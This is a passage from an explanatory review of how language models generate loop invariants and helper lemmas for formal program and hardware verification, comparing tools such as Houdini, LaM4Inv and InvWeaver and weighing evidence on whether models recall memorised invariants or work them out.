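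Akhond and colleagues acknowledge that some of the 11 problems GPT-4o lost may have had no valid combination. For example, in the program that keeps adding 7, at least one of "x > 0" and "x ≠ 700" meets each of the three conditions, but "x > 0 and x ≠ 700" fails preservation. In a smaller test that avoids this issue, the researchers took ten problems and placed a known correct invariant among the partial answers by hand, so the model only had to pick it out. None of the model's 50 outputs for each problem matched it.

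The best reported result for generation, 78%, comes from prompts that combined instructions with worked examples, but it excludes the 53% of those prompts that exceeded the model's input limit. The best rate on the full set is 76%, from worked examples alone. These examples were sometimes very similar to the problem. In one published case, the example has the same starting values and loop as the problem and a nearly identical claim, so part of the 76% may come from adapting the example's answer.

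Repair succeeded less often than generation. GPT-4o fixed 6% of 420 wrong invariants when told which condition had failed, and 16% when also given a counterexample. Some of the successful repairs only deleted a stray word that the checker could not parse. In one case that Akhond and colleagues traced, the model revised its invariant to allow n = −1, then n = −2, and eventually returned to its first version.

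### Finding the clauses and joining them

If a model can write the right clauses but cannot combine them into an invariant, an ordinary program can. The idea is older than language models. *On Scaling Data-Driven Loop Invariant Inference* (2019) describes LoopInvGen, a tool that first finds useful features of the program's states and then combines them into an invariant.

Clause2Inv, a tool from 2025, applies the same division of labour to language models. *LimICE* (2026) gives the reason that models struggle to guess a complete invariant but may produce all of its components over several guesses. A tool that discards each failed guess entirely loses those components.

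*BALI* (2026), which builds on Clause2Inv, describes how Clause2Inv works. The model writes single clauses, such as "a > 1", without "and" or "or", and the tool stores every clause from every round. A combiner builds candidate invariants from them, and an SMT solver checks each candidate against the three conditions. If the start condition fails, the tool prompts the model for clauses that fit the initial state. If the exit condition fails, it prompts for stronger clauses. The tool also stores counterexamples and returns them to the model. The model writes new clauses only when the combiner has run out of candidates.

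The possible combinations of clauses are few enough for a machine to search. The six clauses of the loop that climbs and falls can form 64 groups joined by "and", and about 2,000 pairs of these groups joined by "or". A model that writes the whole formula at once has to find one of the few correct combinations in a single attempt.

Loopy, from 2023, uses a simpler method called Houdini, developed for Java programs in 2001. Houdini joins all the clauses with "and" and deletes any clause that fails the start condition. It then deletes any clause that a pass through the loop can make false when all the remaining clauses hold before the pass, and repeats this last step until nothing changes. This leaves the largest subset of the original clauses that is inductive when joined by "and".

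Suppose a model proposes "x mod 7 = 0", "x > 0", "x ≠ 700" and "x mod 7 = 3" for the program that adds 7. Houdini deletes the first, which is false at the start, and keeps the other three. It keeps "x ≠ 700" because "x mod 7 = 3" excludes 693, the value that would become 700 after adding 7. If the model had not proposed "x mod 7 = 3", Houdini would have deleted "x ≠ 700" and kept only "x > 0", which is too weak.

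Houdini never joins clauses with "or", which seriously limits it on the loop that climbs and falls. Even when the model supplies all six correct clauses, Houdini deletes four of them. It deletes "x ≥ 50" and "x + y = 99" because they are false at the start, then "x ≤ 49" and "y = x + 1" because the pass to x = 50 breaks them. The remaining invariant, "x ≥ 0 and y ≥ −1", is true and inductive but cannot prove that x ends at 100.

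LaM4Inv, from 2024, tests whether each candidate statement is true, while Houdini tests whether it is inductive together with the others. *InvWeaver* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes LaM4Inv as prompting a model for candidates, removing incorrect ones with a verifier's counterexamples, and reassembling the rest. The verifier is ESBMC, a bounded model checker, which examines every run up to a limited number of steps. This filter would keep "x ≠ 700" even if the model had not written "x mod 7 = 3", and the model could then add the missing clause in a later round.

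When a tool that reassembles pieces of the model's guesses succeeds where whole guesses fail, the guesses already contained the right pieces and only their combination was wrong. How often this happens is hard to estimate. Wu and colleagues ran LaM4Inv and LEMUR, which tests each guess whole, with the same model, GPT-5.5, and both tools rely on ESBMC. LaM4Inv solved 83 of 152 problems and LEMUR solved 71. Reassembly may account for some of the 12-problem difference, but the tools also differ in other ways.

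Running Houdini on the stored clauses from a model's failed guesses could give a more direct count of the instances that needed only combining these clauses with "and", separating them from those that needed a new clause or an "or". If any selection of the stored clauses, joined by "and", proves the claim, then Houdini's larger selection proves it too, provided the solver reaches a verdict on every query.

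Invariants that need "or" often describe loops whose behaviour changes partway through. *Compositional Loop Invariant Inference for Multiphase Programs via Structured Neurosymbolic Reasoning* (2026) presents CLOVER, a tool for such loops. CLOVER has the model work on one sequence of branches at a time. After a failure, it finds the sequence responsible and repairs only that sequence's part of the invariant.

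### Several loops that depend on each other

With nested loops, a clause missing from one loop's invariant can cause a failure in another loop. Wu and colleagues' main example is a short sorting program. They call it bubble sort, but it inserts each element into an already sorted part of the array. The outer loop takes the next element, and the inner loop moves it down by swapping it with its neighbour until it is in place.

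Suppose the array is 2, 5, 7, 3 and the program is inserting the 3. After one swap the array is 2, 5, 3, 7. The inner loop's invariant needs three clauses about order:

- The elements before the moving one are in order (2, 5).
- The moving element and those after it are in order (3, 7).
- No element before the moving one exceeds any element after it (2 and 5 do not exceed 7).

LEMUR, LaM4Inv and another tool, AutoSpec, failed to produce the second and third clauses. The third clause is easy to overlook because the outer loop doesn't need it once the inner loop has finished, but the second clause is not inductive without it. For example, the array 2, 9, 3, 7 satisfies the first two clauses, although the program never reaches it, just as the earlier program never reaches 693. The next swap would turn it into 2, 3, 9, 7, which violates the second clause because the moving element and those after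 it (3, 9, 7) are out of order.

The checker reports this failure at the outer loop, although the error is in the inner loop's invariant. The outer invariant, that the elements processed so far are in order, is correct, but the checker can't prove that the loop preserves it, because that proof relies on what the inner invariant guarantees. A tool that responds by revising the outer invariant leaves the error in place.

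InvWeaver records which loops depend on which. For nested loops, it starts with the outermost and tells the model what each inner loop has to establish. When a condition fails, it computes the weakest precondition, which is the least demanding condition that, if true before a piece of code runs, guarantees a given result afterward. The model then uses this precondition to decide which loop's invariant to change.

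Wu and colleagues tested InvWeaver on 67 numerical programs from earlier collections and 85 algorithms from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*. InvWeaver solved 68 of the 70 programs with one loop and 72 of the 82 with several, while LaM4Inv solved 47 and 36. LaM4Inv's lower success rate on programs with several loops may not be due only to the additional loops, because 58 of those 82 programs come from the textbook, compared with 27 of the 70 with one loop. The textbook programs are harder for other reasons too, since they use arrays, trees and graphs, and their invariants often need "for all" statements. The effect of additional loops looks different when the results are split by source.

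| Tool | Numerical, one loop (43) | Numerical, several loops (24) | Textbook, one loop (27) | Textbook, several loops (58) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAutomizer (no language model) | 65% | 58% | 26% | 24% |
| LEMUR | 81% | 67% | 26% | 22% |
| LaM4Inv | 91% | 79% | 30% | 29% |
| AutoSpec | 91% | 75% | 70% | 38% |
| InvWeaver | 95% | 100% | 100% | 83% |

The performance of LEMUR and LaM4Inv drops far more when the programs change from numerical to textbook than when loops are added, and within the textbook set additional loops make almost no difference. Wu and colleagues attribute much of the drop on textbook programs to ESBMC, which often fails to confirm even well-formed invariants about arrays and memory. So these two tools may fail on textbook programs before the number of loops can matter.

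AutoSpec's results are the best evidence that additional loops are hard in themselves, since its success rate on textbook programs falls from 70% to 38%. Wu and colleagues report that AutoSpec solved 49 programs with one loop, but their counts by source add up to 58. The table uses the counts by source, which agree with their later comparison of the two datasets.

Removing parts of InvWeaver reduced the number of problems it solved. With GPT-5.5, the full system solved 140 of the 152 problems. It solved 117 when it processed loops in sequence without telling the model what each loop had to guarantee for the others, and 110 when it told the model only which conditions had failed, without a computed target. The 30-problem gap between the full system and the version without targets suggests that the model can often write the missing clause when told what the clause has to achieve. Part of the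 gap may come from additional attempts, though. On the problems it solved, the full system averaged 2.9 proposals and 144 seconds, compared with 1.1 proposals and 36 seconds without the targets.

### Memory and pointers

Programs that build lists and trees need invariants about the shape of memory. *Towards General Loop Invariant Generation* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark of 312 such programs, including 187 from university coursework and 83 from the Linux kernel and other system software. The benchmark's claims cover memory safety, for example that a pointer to a list still leads to a well-formed list, but not what the program computes.

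Partway through the reversal of a linked list, one pointer leads to the part already reversed and another to the part not yet reversed. The invariant must state that both parts are proper lists and that they share no memory, since otherwise a change to one could corrupt the other. Separation logic expresses the separation with a special "and", which asserts that two statements describe separate regions of memory. A model therefore has to find the right clauses, write them in an unfamiliar notation, and use this second "and" as well as the ordinary one.

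GPT-4 found a valid invariant for 12.5% of the programs on its first attempt and for 17.7% within eight attempts. Within eight attempts, it succeeded on 34% of the programs with singly linked lists and 14% of those with doubly linked lists, in which each element also points back to the previous one. SLING, which uses no language model, succeeded on 21.8% of all the programs. AutoSpec, designed for numerical programs, solved none.

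Liu and colleagues raised the rate to 43% with a much smaller model, with 350 million parameters. Their system runs the loop symbolically, using unknown values instead of particular ones, and records the state of memory after zero, one, two and more passes. In the reversal example, the chain of reversed elements grows by one link each pass. The model only has to recognise that pattern and replace it with a name, "a list segment from here to there", and a solver checks the replacement. The researchers trained the model for this step by expanding definitions of data structures and having it recover the original names.

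The first-attempt rate fell from 39% to 28% without augmented training data, then to 8% without any of the special training, and then to zero without symbolic execution. Most of the ability therefore came from training on one narrow step, which suggests that the model had difficulty getting from the program text to a general description of memory. The experiment doesn't show whether this is true of current models, because GPT-4 and the small model are both several generations old.

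### Helper statements for hardware

In *Large Lemma Miners*, Peled, Kroening and colleagues (2026) gave six models 109 tasks, each with a circuit design and a true claim about it. The models wrote helper statements, or lemmas, to make the claim inductive. In one set-up, each model had up to seven rounds and got feedback after each one on which of its lemmas held. At least one model solved 98 of the tasks this way.

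| Model | Lemmas written | Held for 30 steps | Inductive alone | Tasks solved (of 109) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 6,251 | 80% | 33% | 94 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 8,290 | 83% | 40% | 89 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 10,255 | 77% | 35% | 89 |
| GPT-5 | 8,090 | 74% | 39% | 84 |
| Claude 4 | 6,465 | 72% | 36% | 84 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 10,479 | 69% | 31% | 79 |

About three quarters of the lemmas survived a search for violations within 30 steps, but fewer than half of these were inductive on their own. The most common defect was therefore that a lemma needed other lemmas to be inductive, as "x ≠ 700" does. Models with a larger share of surviving lemmas generally solved more tasks, but the share that was inductive alone had no clear relation to the number solved. This evidence is weak because it covers only six models. The lemmas also come disproportionately from difficult tasks, because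 a run ends when the task is solved.

Peled and colleagues assemble the lemmas by machine, but with a simplified method. They start with the individually inductive lemmas, then move on to the other surviving ones, adding one at a time and testing the collection after each addition. A single unhelpful lemma early in the second group can make every later collection fail the test. Houdini would delete that lemma and continue, so some tasks may be unsolved because of how the tool assembles the lemmas.

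Three of the 109 claims refer to three or more consecutive clock ticks, and these account for two of the 11 unsolved tasks. One of those two tasks uses the same circuit as a task the models solved, whose claim spans only two ticks, so the circuit's length and structure cannot explain the difference. The claim in a third unsolved task joins six separate requirements.

The researchers also made 25 variants of seven small programs that they had translated from C into circuits. The models had no difficulty with swapped variable names or different constants, but they struggled when a variant required an additional lemma, for example because a number could overflow or a variable had no starting value. The number of facts a proof needs may therefore matter more than how unfamiliar the program looks.

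On two designs, proofs failed even though the content of the lemmas was right. The models wrote a valid set of lemmas for a large buffer, but the induction check exceeded its two-minute limit. JasperGold, a commercial tool, can finish the same check in that time. For the larger versions of an arbiter, a circuit that decides which of several requests to serve, some models wrote lemmas with loops that the hardware language doesn't allow. The same lemmas worked with the loops written out in full.

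### Which features predict failure

These studies point to data structures in memory, "for all" statements, dependencies between loops, and the number of separate facts that a proof needs, but none of them varied length, nesting and solver difficulty independently. The textbook algorithms in Wu and colleagues' study average 2.6 loops, compared with 1.6 for the numerical programs, but they also need different logic and put more load on the solver. Every program in Liu and colleagues' benchmark involves memory, so there is no matched group of programs that don't.

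Solver difficulty is the easiest of these to examine separately, because one can run conventional tools on the same tasks. It is a poor guide to how difficult a task is for a model. Peled and colleagues identified 31 tasks that at least one of three conventional tools could not prove within ten minutes. The models' lemmas led to a proof within an hour for 27 of them. One of these was a counter on which all three tools ran for an hour without a result, while the models' lemmas led to a proof in about 30 seconds. But all three conventional tools proved a medium-sized version of the arbiter within five seconds, one of them in under three, while the system with language models ran out of time.

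The most informative comparisons hold most things fixed, such as those between two claims about the same circuit and between variants of the seven small programs. Both suggest that failure depends on the proof a claim requires, which is hard to determine from the program text. A predictor based on line counts or nesting depth could not distinguish the two claims about the circuit.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

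A much larger project from October 2026 is also evidence against program size as an explanation. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. Each test has an entry point, where an input enters the library's code.

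EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 of these entry points. Each proof shows that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on every input smaller than 64 megabytes. The guarantee holds within a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, so it depends on that model's accuracy.

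OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes a system that automatically turned each existing test into a formal specification, which Claude then proved in the proof assistant Rocq. The proofs total about 180 million lines. The proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, far larger than the C programs in the *Quokka* experiments, took about 600,000 lines. With inputs of up to 64 megabytes, a loop can run too many times for a proof to treat each pass separately. Proofs on this scale must therefore contain invariants or equivalent inductive arguments.

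Many of the documented failures come from bugs in the libraries. While working on the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that earlier tests had missed, and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. In such a case, no invariant can prove the claim until someone fixes the bug, and a benchmark that assumed the claim was true would have counted the missing proof as the model's failure.

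The figure of 123 is a count of libraries with finished proofs, not a success rate, so it can't be compared directly with the benchmark percentages. The tasks also differ, because proving that a program never crashes mostly requires bounds on positions and sizes, while proving that it sorts correctly requires statements about how elements relate. Claude also proved at least one claim of the more demanding kind, that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format follows its published specification.

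## Whether models recall familiar invariants or work them out

The 123 libraries and most of the programs that researchers use to test invariants are public code. Language models learn from very large collections of public text, so a model may have seen a test program, or one much like it, during training. This suggests that a model succeeds when it has seen a similar problem solved and fails otherwise.

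### What the recall explanation predicts

The explanation is that, among instances with equally difficult proofs, a model is more likely to succeed on those that are more similar to solved examples in its training data. The comparison has to hold difficulty equal because familiar programs also tend to be short and simple, so a model that worked everything out from scratch would do well on them too.

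A model could remember a particular program together with its invariant, such as the program that starts at 3 and keeps adding 7, with "x mod 7 = 3". Or it could remember a template, for example that when a loop adds k to a variable, the variable's remainder on division by k never changes. The template works for any names and numbers, provided the model recognises the kind of loop and fills in the details correctly. People who verify programs rely on templates as well, and at that point recalling an invariant and working it out are hard to tell apart. It is much easier to test whether a model depends on particular texts. If it does, four predictions follow:

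- Success should fall if somebody renames x or adds an unrelated variable, although the proof stays the same.
- If the program starts at 4 instead of 3, the claim that x is never 700 remains true, but the invariant becomes "x mod 7 = 4". A model that relies on memory should sometimes write the old invariant, which fails the start condition.
- Programs that appeared after the cutoff date of the model's training data should be harder than equally complex older ones.
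- Further training on solved examples should help most with programs that resemble them.

Most experiments test the first prediction, but success can fall after an edit for other reasons. The edited program may be longer or take longer to check. The edit may remove names that help human readers as well as models. A model that picks its words partly at random may also fail on a second attempt at the same program. The second prediction is more specific, because little besides recall would make a model write the invariant of a program it wasn't given.

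### Irrelevant code in familiar loops

In *RE-IMAGINE*, Xu, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) edited 250 C programs from Loop, the problem set that Loopy's developers assembled. In their example, x starts at 1 and y at 0. While y is below 100,000, each pass adds y to x and then adds 1 to y. The claim is that x ≥ y at the end. This is not inductive, because x = 0 and y = 0 satisfy it but after one pass become x = 0 and y = 1, which do not. One invariant that works is "either x = 1 and y = 0, or x ≥ y ≥ 1".

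The researchers made five versions of each program.

| Edit | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Junk Hint | New variables with names such as junk_0, which have nothing to do with x and y |
| Junk No-Hint | Similar variables with ordinary names, such as g0 |
| Read Original | New variables computed partly from x and y |
| Write Original | An expression that always equals zero, added to x or y |
| X-Original | The previous two edits together |

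The expression (a + b)² − a² − b² − 2ab, for instance, is zero for all values of a and b. None of the edits changes the value of x or y at any point, so the original invariant remains valid in all five versions. Xu and colleagues also kept only programs for which Frama-C, a verifier for C, could confirm the original invariant in every version, so no edit made the known answer uncheckable. A model could still write a different correct invariant on which Frama-C timed out, and that counted as the model's failure.

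The models are from the Phi, Llama and GPT families and date from 2024 or earlier. Smaller models did worse when the programs contained junk variables, and worse still when the names no longer marked those variables as junk. X-Original significantly lowered every model's success. Xu and colleagues also found such drops on three other benchmarks, and they interpret them all as a sign that the models rely partly on statistical recall.

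For invariants, the experiment supports a weaker conclusion. The original invariant stays valid, so a model that recognised the program and recited a stored answer would still pass. The fall happened either because the edits prevented recognition or because the model was working from the program text and the added text misled it. Both junk edits add the same kind of code, but only one labels it as irrelevant, so the difference between their results points at least partly to the second explanation. X-Original also changes the reasoning that the proof needs, because showing that x ≥ y still holds after a loop iteration requires noticing that the added expression is zero.

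The prompt may also have caused some of the fall. Its instructions were to include upper and lower bounds for all variables, and any fixed relations between them, so each junk variable adds statements that the model has to get right. In the published example, junk_0 starts at 1 and becomes 178 on the first pass, so an answer that includes "junk_0 = 178" fails the start condition even if its clauses about x and y are correct. Houdini would delete that clause and keep the rest, but the grading that Xu and colleagues describe has no such step.

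Models' results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, are better evidence of recall. Most models answered about 95% of the original questions correctly, but nearly all scored around 10 percentage points lower when only the numbers changed. The solution steps stayed the same, and only about 3% of the edited questions checked by hand were faulty. Harder arithmetic might explain part of the drop.

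Xu and colleagues avoided changing numbers in the loop programs because a change can make the claim false, and then no invariant can prove it. If x starts at 101 in a loop that counts up to 100, the claim that x ends at 100 is wrong. This is a good reason to avoid random changes, but a careful change can keep the claim true, as when the program that adds 7 starts at 4. Without number changes, the Loop experiment lacks the edit that would best reveal a memorised invariant.

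### Programs solved only after an edit

*Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (Le-Cong, Le and Murray, 2025) uses its benchmark, FormalBench, to measure how often editing a program makes a model fail where it had succeeded. FormalBench contains 700 Java programs. For each one, a model writes a full specification, which includes what the program requires, what it guarantees and its loop invariants, and the verifier OpenJML checks it. The robustness test uses 1,794 edited versions that behave the same as the originals, produced by changes such as renaming variables or rewriting a "switch" statement as a series of "if" statements. The flip rate is the share of these versions that a model fails, counting only those whose original it solved. The three models tested date from 2024.

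| Model | Success on originals | Success on edited versions | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 9.3% | 7.8% | 27.2% |
| GPT-4o | 11.9% | 10.9% | 29.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.0% | 8.3% | 39.2% |

Le-Cong and colleagues conclude that the models depend critically on the form of a program rather than its meaning. But overall success fell by less than two percentage points despite the high flip rates, so the models must also have solved edited programs whose originals they had failed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, solved 10 of every 100 originals. With a flip rate of 39.2%, it would lose about 4 of those after editing and keep 6, but it solved 8.3 of every 100 edited versions, so it must have gained about 2. (The calculation is approximate because some programs have more edited versions than others.) Recall would explain the losses, since an edit makes a program less familiar,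 but for the same reason it would not explain the gains.

Random variation would produce both, because the models ran at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that makes their output vary between attempts. Some answers would have flipped even if the programs had stayed the same. The published comparison doesn't report how many, so the flip rate is hard to interpret. Some flips also have causes other than bad reasoning about the program. The most common failures on FormalBench are syntax errors, and a specification that OpenJML can neither prove nor refute doesn't count as a success either. The net falls of 1.0 to 1.7 points are a better estimate of how much harm the edits did.

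Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025) found the same pattern of gains and losses on an easier task. In *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, they asked models to predict what a Python program returns for a given input and to explain why. Qwen2.5-Coder, from 2024, gave the right answer for 62.6% of the original programs in LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems. For another 29.4%, it got the original wrong but was right on at least one version edited without changing the program's behavior. On a different benchmark, Google's Gemini 3 got 76.8% of the originals right, and a further 14.4% right after the variables were renamed. If its success had depended on familiar names, new names should not have helped so often.

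The same study reports drops of up to 70% after some edits, with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 among the worst affected. These figures need caution because they seem to count solved programs as a share of the whole benchmark, including programs that the edit could not change. If so, a perfect model would show a 70-point drop for any edit that applies to only 30% of the programs, which would also explain why the most accurate models appear so fragile. The largest drops came from loop unrolling, which moves the last pass or two of a loop to after the loop and so applies only to programs with a suitable loop. The number of programs each edit could change would settle the question, but the paper doesn't give it. In an earlier version of the paper, with six of the nine models, no single edit changed a model's accuracy by more than about 8 points.

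Orvalho and Kwiatkowska also had experts read the explanations that the models gave for LiveCodeBench. For most of the models trained for code, between 10% and 50% of correct predictions rested on flawed reasoning. The share was 55% for the small general model Llama 3.2, but only 0.2% for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, both from late 2025. So the finding that models are often right for the wrong reasons applies mainly to older and smaller models, at least on this task. The two newer models may have trained on LiveCodeBench, which dates from 2024, but memorising a program's output would not by itself enable them to explain correctly how the program reaches it.

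*Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (September 2026), a hardware study, again used small models from 2024. It measured how many correct results two models lost after edits to a circuit's description that didn't change the circuit's behaviour. When redundant parentheses were added, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B lost 21.8% of its correct results and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite lost 27.0%. Renaming led to losses of 10.2% and 19.5%, even though it raised DeepSeek's overall accuracy by 9.8 percentage points. A model that recognised circuits by their names should have lost more correct results from renaming than from added parentheses. The study doesn't settle the cause, but its candidates include coding-style habits and the way the model's input is split into tokens.

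Nobody seems to have repeated the Loop or FormalBench experiments on models from 2026. The closest substitute is the circuit variants by Peled and colleagues. Models as recent as Claude 4.7 Opus had trouble with additional lemmas in these variants, but not with new names or constants. We would expect the opposite if the models were recalling particular texts, although the variants come from only seven programs.

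### Whether public benchmarks give the answers away

Researchers often respond to worries about training data by pointing out that a benchmark contains problems without solutions, so a model may have read every program in it without ever seeing an invariant for any of them. Peled and colleagues make this argument about their circuits, whose designs are public but whose helper lemmas are not. King and colleagues instead take precautions, drawing many of their programs from works published after the training cutoff of their model, OpenAI's o4-mini, and translating older ones from C to Java.

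The strongest version of the argument concerns verification conditions, the logical formulas that a verifier derives from an annotated program and has to prove. *Neural Theorem Proving for Verification Conditions* (2026) presents a benchmark of these formulas. The source programs and their annotations are public, but verifiers usually discard the formulas they generate from them. The researchers also made the formulas so much more complicated that existing automatic provers fail on most of them. A model can't have memorised proofs of these formulas if no proofs existed.

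This is a convincing argument against copying, but a weaker one against the use of templates, because a model can learn an invariant from a different program. Suppose a benchmark contains a loop that adds 1, 2, 3 and so on to a total, and nobody has published an invariant for that exact program. Textbooks still contain many loops that do the same thing, together with the formula total = n(n + 1)/2. The translation from C to Java has the same weakness, since an invariant such as "x mod 7 = 3" is the same in both languages. Peled and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own dataset, where some circuits began as C programs whose invariants may be online and carry over to the circuits.

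It is unknown how often models adapt a similar answer from memory. GPT-4o probably benefited from adapting the worked examples that Akhond and colleagues gave it, some of which were nearly identical to the problem. But those examples were in the prompt, and using them there is easier than recalling them from training.

Programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, normally come with their invariants because they don't verify without them, so models may have seen those invariants in training. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) therefore tests for prior exposure more directly. Models had to write specifications, invariants and proof helpers (extra statements that guide the verifier) for 110 Dafny programs. With repeated attempts and error messages, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together solved 98.2% of them.

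The researchers then fitted a formula that predicts success from three counts in the human-written solution: lines of code, lines of annotation and proof helpers. For a randomly chosen success and failure, the formula gives the success the higher probability about 91% of the time. With the other counts fixed, each additional proof helper lowers the odds of success by about 44%, and each additional line of code lowers them by about 7%. The researchers also added the collection each program came from, as a measure of the program's age and availability, but this did not improve the predictions (p = 0.67).

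This result is evidence against recall, but the measure of exposure is crude, because old collections can contain obscure programs and new ones can contain textbook exercises. Program length may also partly reflect familiarity, since the best-known algorithms are short. In that case, some of the effect of program size in the formula would actually be due to recall.

Two other checks in the study support the same conclusion. GPT-4, whose training data ends before the source repositories appeared, solved 29.1% of the programs within five attempts without feedback, compared with 36.4% for GPT-5.2 in its non-reasoning mode.

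The gap of about 7 points includes any benefit from exposure as well as general progress between the two models, so exposure probably explains little of GPT-5.2's success in this setting. With error messages and ten attempts, the gap is much wider (34.5% versus 70.0%), which may reflect better use of feedback. The researchers also found that 106 of the 110 generated specifications were logically equivalent to the human ones but only 12 had the same wording, so the models were rarely reciting a published text.

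### Changing what the model has learned

Researchers can't easily find out what a commercial model saw in training, but they can train a small model further and measure what changes. Others have done this for Lyapunov functions by training transformers on generated problems. Measuring the change can help separate missing knowledge, where the model never learned the fact or template a proof needs, from missing skill, where it learned the fact or template but can't select it, adapt it or write it in an acceptable form.

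Pinto and colleagues trained models on three versions of the invariants that UAutomizer finds. The first is the raw output. The second removes clutter such as redundant parentheses and clauses that are always true. For the third, another language model, Kimi K2 Thinking, proposed up to four simpler versions of each long invariant, and UAutomizer rechecked them. This produced 7,284 examples. The table gives the share of correct invariants on the 123 hard instances.

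| Model | Before training | Raw | Cleaned | Simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28.5% | 18.7% | 23.3% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.8% | 29.3% | 33.1% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.8% | 29.9% | 30.1% | 42.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 18.4% | 17.1% | 24.9% | 31.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9% | 31.2% | 36.3% | 45.5% |

Raw invariants made two of the five models worse on the hard instances, and on easier instances they lowered Qwen3-4B from 42.3% to 26.9%. This fits the small gain from raw invariants in the *Quokka* experiments. These results suggest that the models did not mainly lack facts about particular programs. If they had, raw invariants should have helped about as much as the simplified ones, since both come from the same solver's proofs.

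Better syntax explains only part of the improvement from simplified invariants. Llama-3.1-8B wrote valid expressions 96.2% of the time before training and 99.7% afterwards, while its share of correct invariants tripled. It may have learned to look for compact relations. But simplification can also add knowledge, because an equation such as 5x + 3y = 300 expresses a general pattern that is hard to see in a list of 21 ranges, so the small models may have learned templates that the larger model had found. The comparison also isn't perfectly controlled, since simplification changes which examples enter the training set and how many versions of each there are.

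Model size limits how much this training helps. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, did not improve in correctness. Qwen3-14B's correctness rose only from 36.3% to 43.4%, still far below that of GPT-5.2, which had none of this training.

King and Koutavas (2026), in *Learning from Mutants*, created training data by applying 26 kinds of mutation to the correct invariants in 1,600 verified Dafny programs from a synthetic collection. One mutation changes "idx ≤ length" to "idx < length", which fails when a loop reaches the end of a list. Each training example contains the program with a mutated invariant, Dafny's error message and the correct invariant as the answer. Some examples contain two or four successive mutations. In a separate set of examples, the invariant is missing and the model has to supply it.

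The researchers trained Gemma-4-E4B, a Google model with about 8 billion parameters, and tested it on 472 programs from DafnyBench with all invariants removed. In the second column of results, the model had up to five attempts at each method and could see the verifier's error messages.

| Version of Gemma-4-E4B | One attempt | Up to five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.1% | 16.5% |
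| Before training, with thinking | 26.7% | 42.8% |
| Trained on single mutations | 36.7% | 39.8% |
| Trained on double mutations | 43.0% | 46.0% |
| Trained on fourfold mutations | 44.7% | 46.2% |
| Trained on removed invariants | 44.3% | 45.6% |
| Trained on all of these | 48.1% | 50.4% |
| The same, with more trainable parameters | 50.8% | 53.6% |

The second row is the most informative about recall. Letting the model write out its reasoning before it answers ("thinking") more than tripled success on the first attempt without further training, so the model already had the knowledge it needed for those additional programs. With five attempts and feedback, the untrained model came within three points of the one trained on removed invariants. Training may therefore have taught Gemma to produce quickly what it could otherwise reach by working longer, although the totals don't show whether the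 two versions solved the same programs.

Adding the mutated examples to those with removed invariants helped little. Combining all the data raised success on the first attempt from 44.3% to 48.1%. That gain is not statistically significant, but the gain with five attempts is. All the examples come from the same 1,600 programs, so the mutations provided no new correct invariants. The combined training also took about seven times as many steps, which may account for some of the gain. Qwen3.5-4B, trained on the same combined data, improved from 9.3% to 53.6%.

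King and Koutavas argue that memorisation doesn't explain their results, because the untrained models did so badly on DafnyBench. This is reasonable but not conclusive, since DafnyBench and its invariants have been public since 2024. The models may already have memorised some of them, and training could have taught the answer format needed to use them. King and Koutavas also checked for overlap between their training and test programs. The closest pair scored 0.12 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, based on shared sequences of five tokens, the units into which a model's input is divided. This rules out near-copies, but the comparison left out the invariants. Two programs with little code in common can still need the same kind of invariant, such as "every element processed so far meets the condition".

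### Which results recall explains

Recall of particular texts is a plausible cause of the ten-point fall on mathematics questions with new numbers, and perhaps of the small net falls on FormalBench. All of these falls were in models from 2024 or earlier. Recall is a poor explanation for why a model solves some programs only after an edit, why parentheses do more harm than new names, why circuit variants became hard only when they needed another lemma, and why Gemma does better with thinking.

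Recall of templates fits more of the evidence, partly because it is harder to refute. A model with the right template still has to recognise where it applies, fill in the numbers and combine it with other clauses, and can fail at any of these steps even on a familiar problem. To separate the steps, researchers could change a program so that its claim stays true but its old invariant becomes false, then count how often a model writes the old one. If the changed program starts at 4 and the model still answers "x mod 7 = 3", it has probably recalled the old invariant. A model that answers "x mod 7 = 5" has chosen the right template but misapplied it.

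## Where a model's reasoning about a loop breaks, and what feedback repairs

According to the execution explanation, many failures resemble the answer "x mod 7 = 5", where the model uses a method that would lead to the invariant but makes a mistake in one step. If so, success should fall as the number of steps grows, even when each step is easy. Models should also often correct their answers once someone points out the faulty step.

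### Following a method with intervals

Abstract interpretation is a standard way for a machine to find invariants. An analyser runs the program on descriptions of sets of values rather than on particular values. The simplest description is an interval for each variable. Suppose a starts at 0 and a loop adds 1 to it while it is below 6. At first, a lies in [0, 0]. After one pass it can be 0 or 1, so the interval at the top of the loop grows to [0, 1], then to [0, 2], and so on up to [0, 6]. A further round changes nothing, since only values below 6 enter the loop and none of them comes out above 6. The analyser has found the invariant 0 ≤ a ≤ 6. The loop stops only when a is at least 6, so a is then exactly 6.

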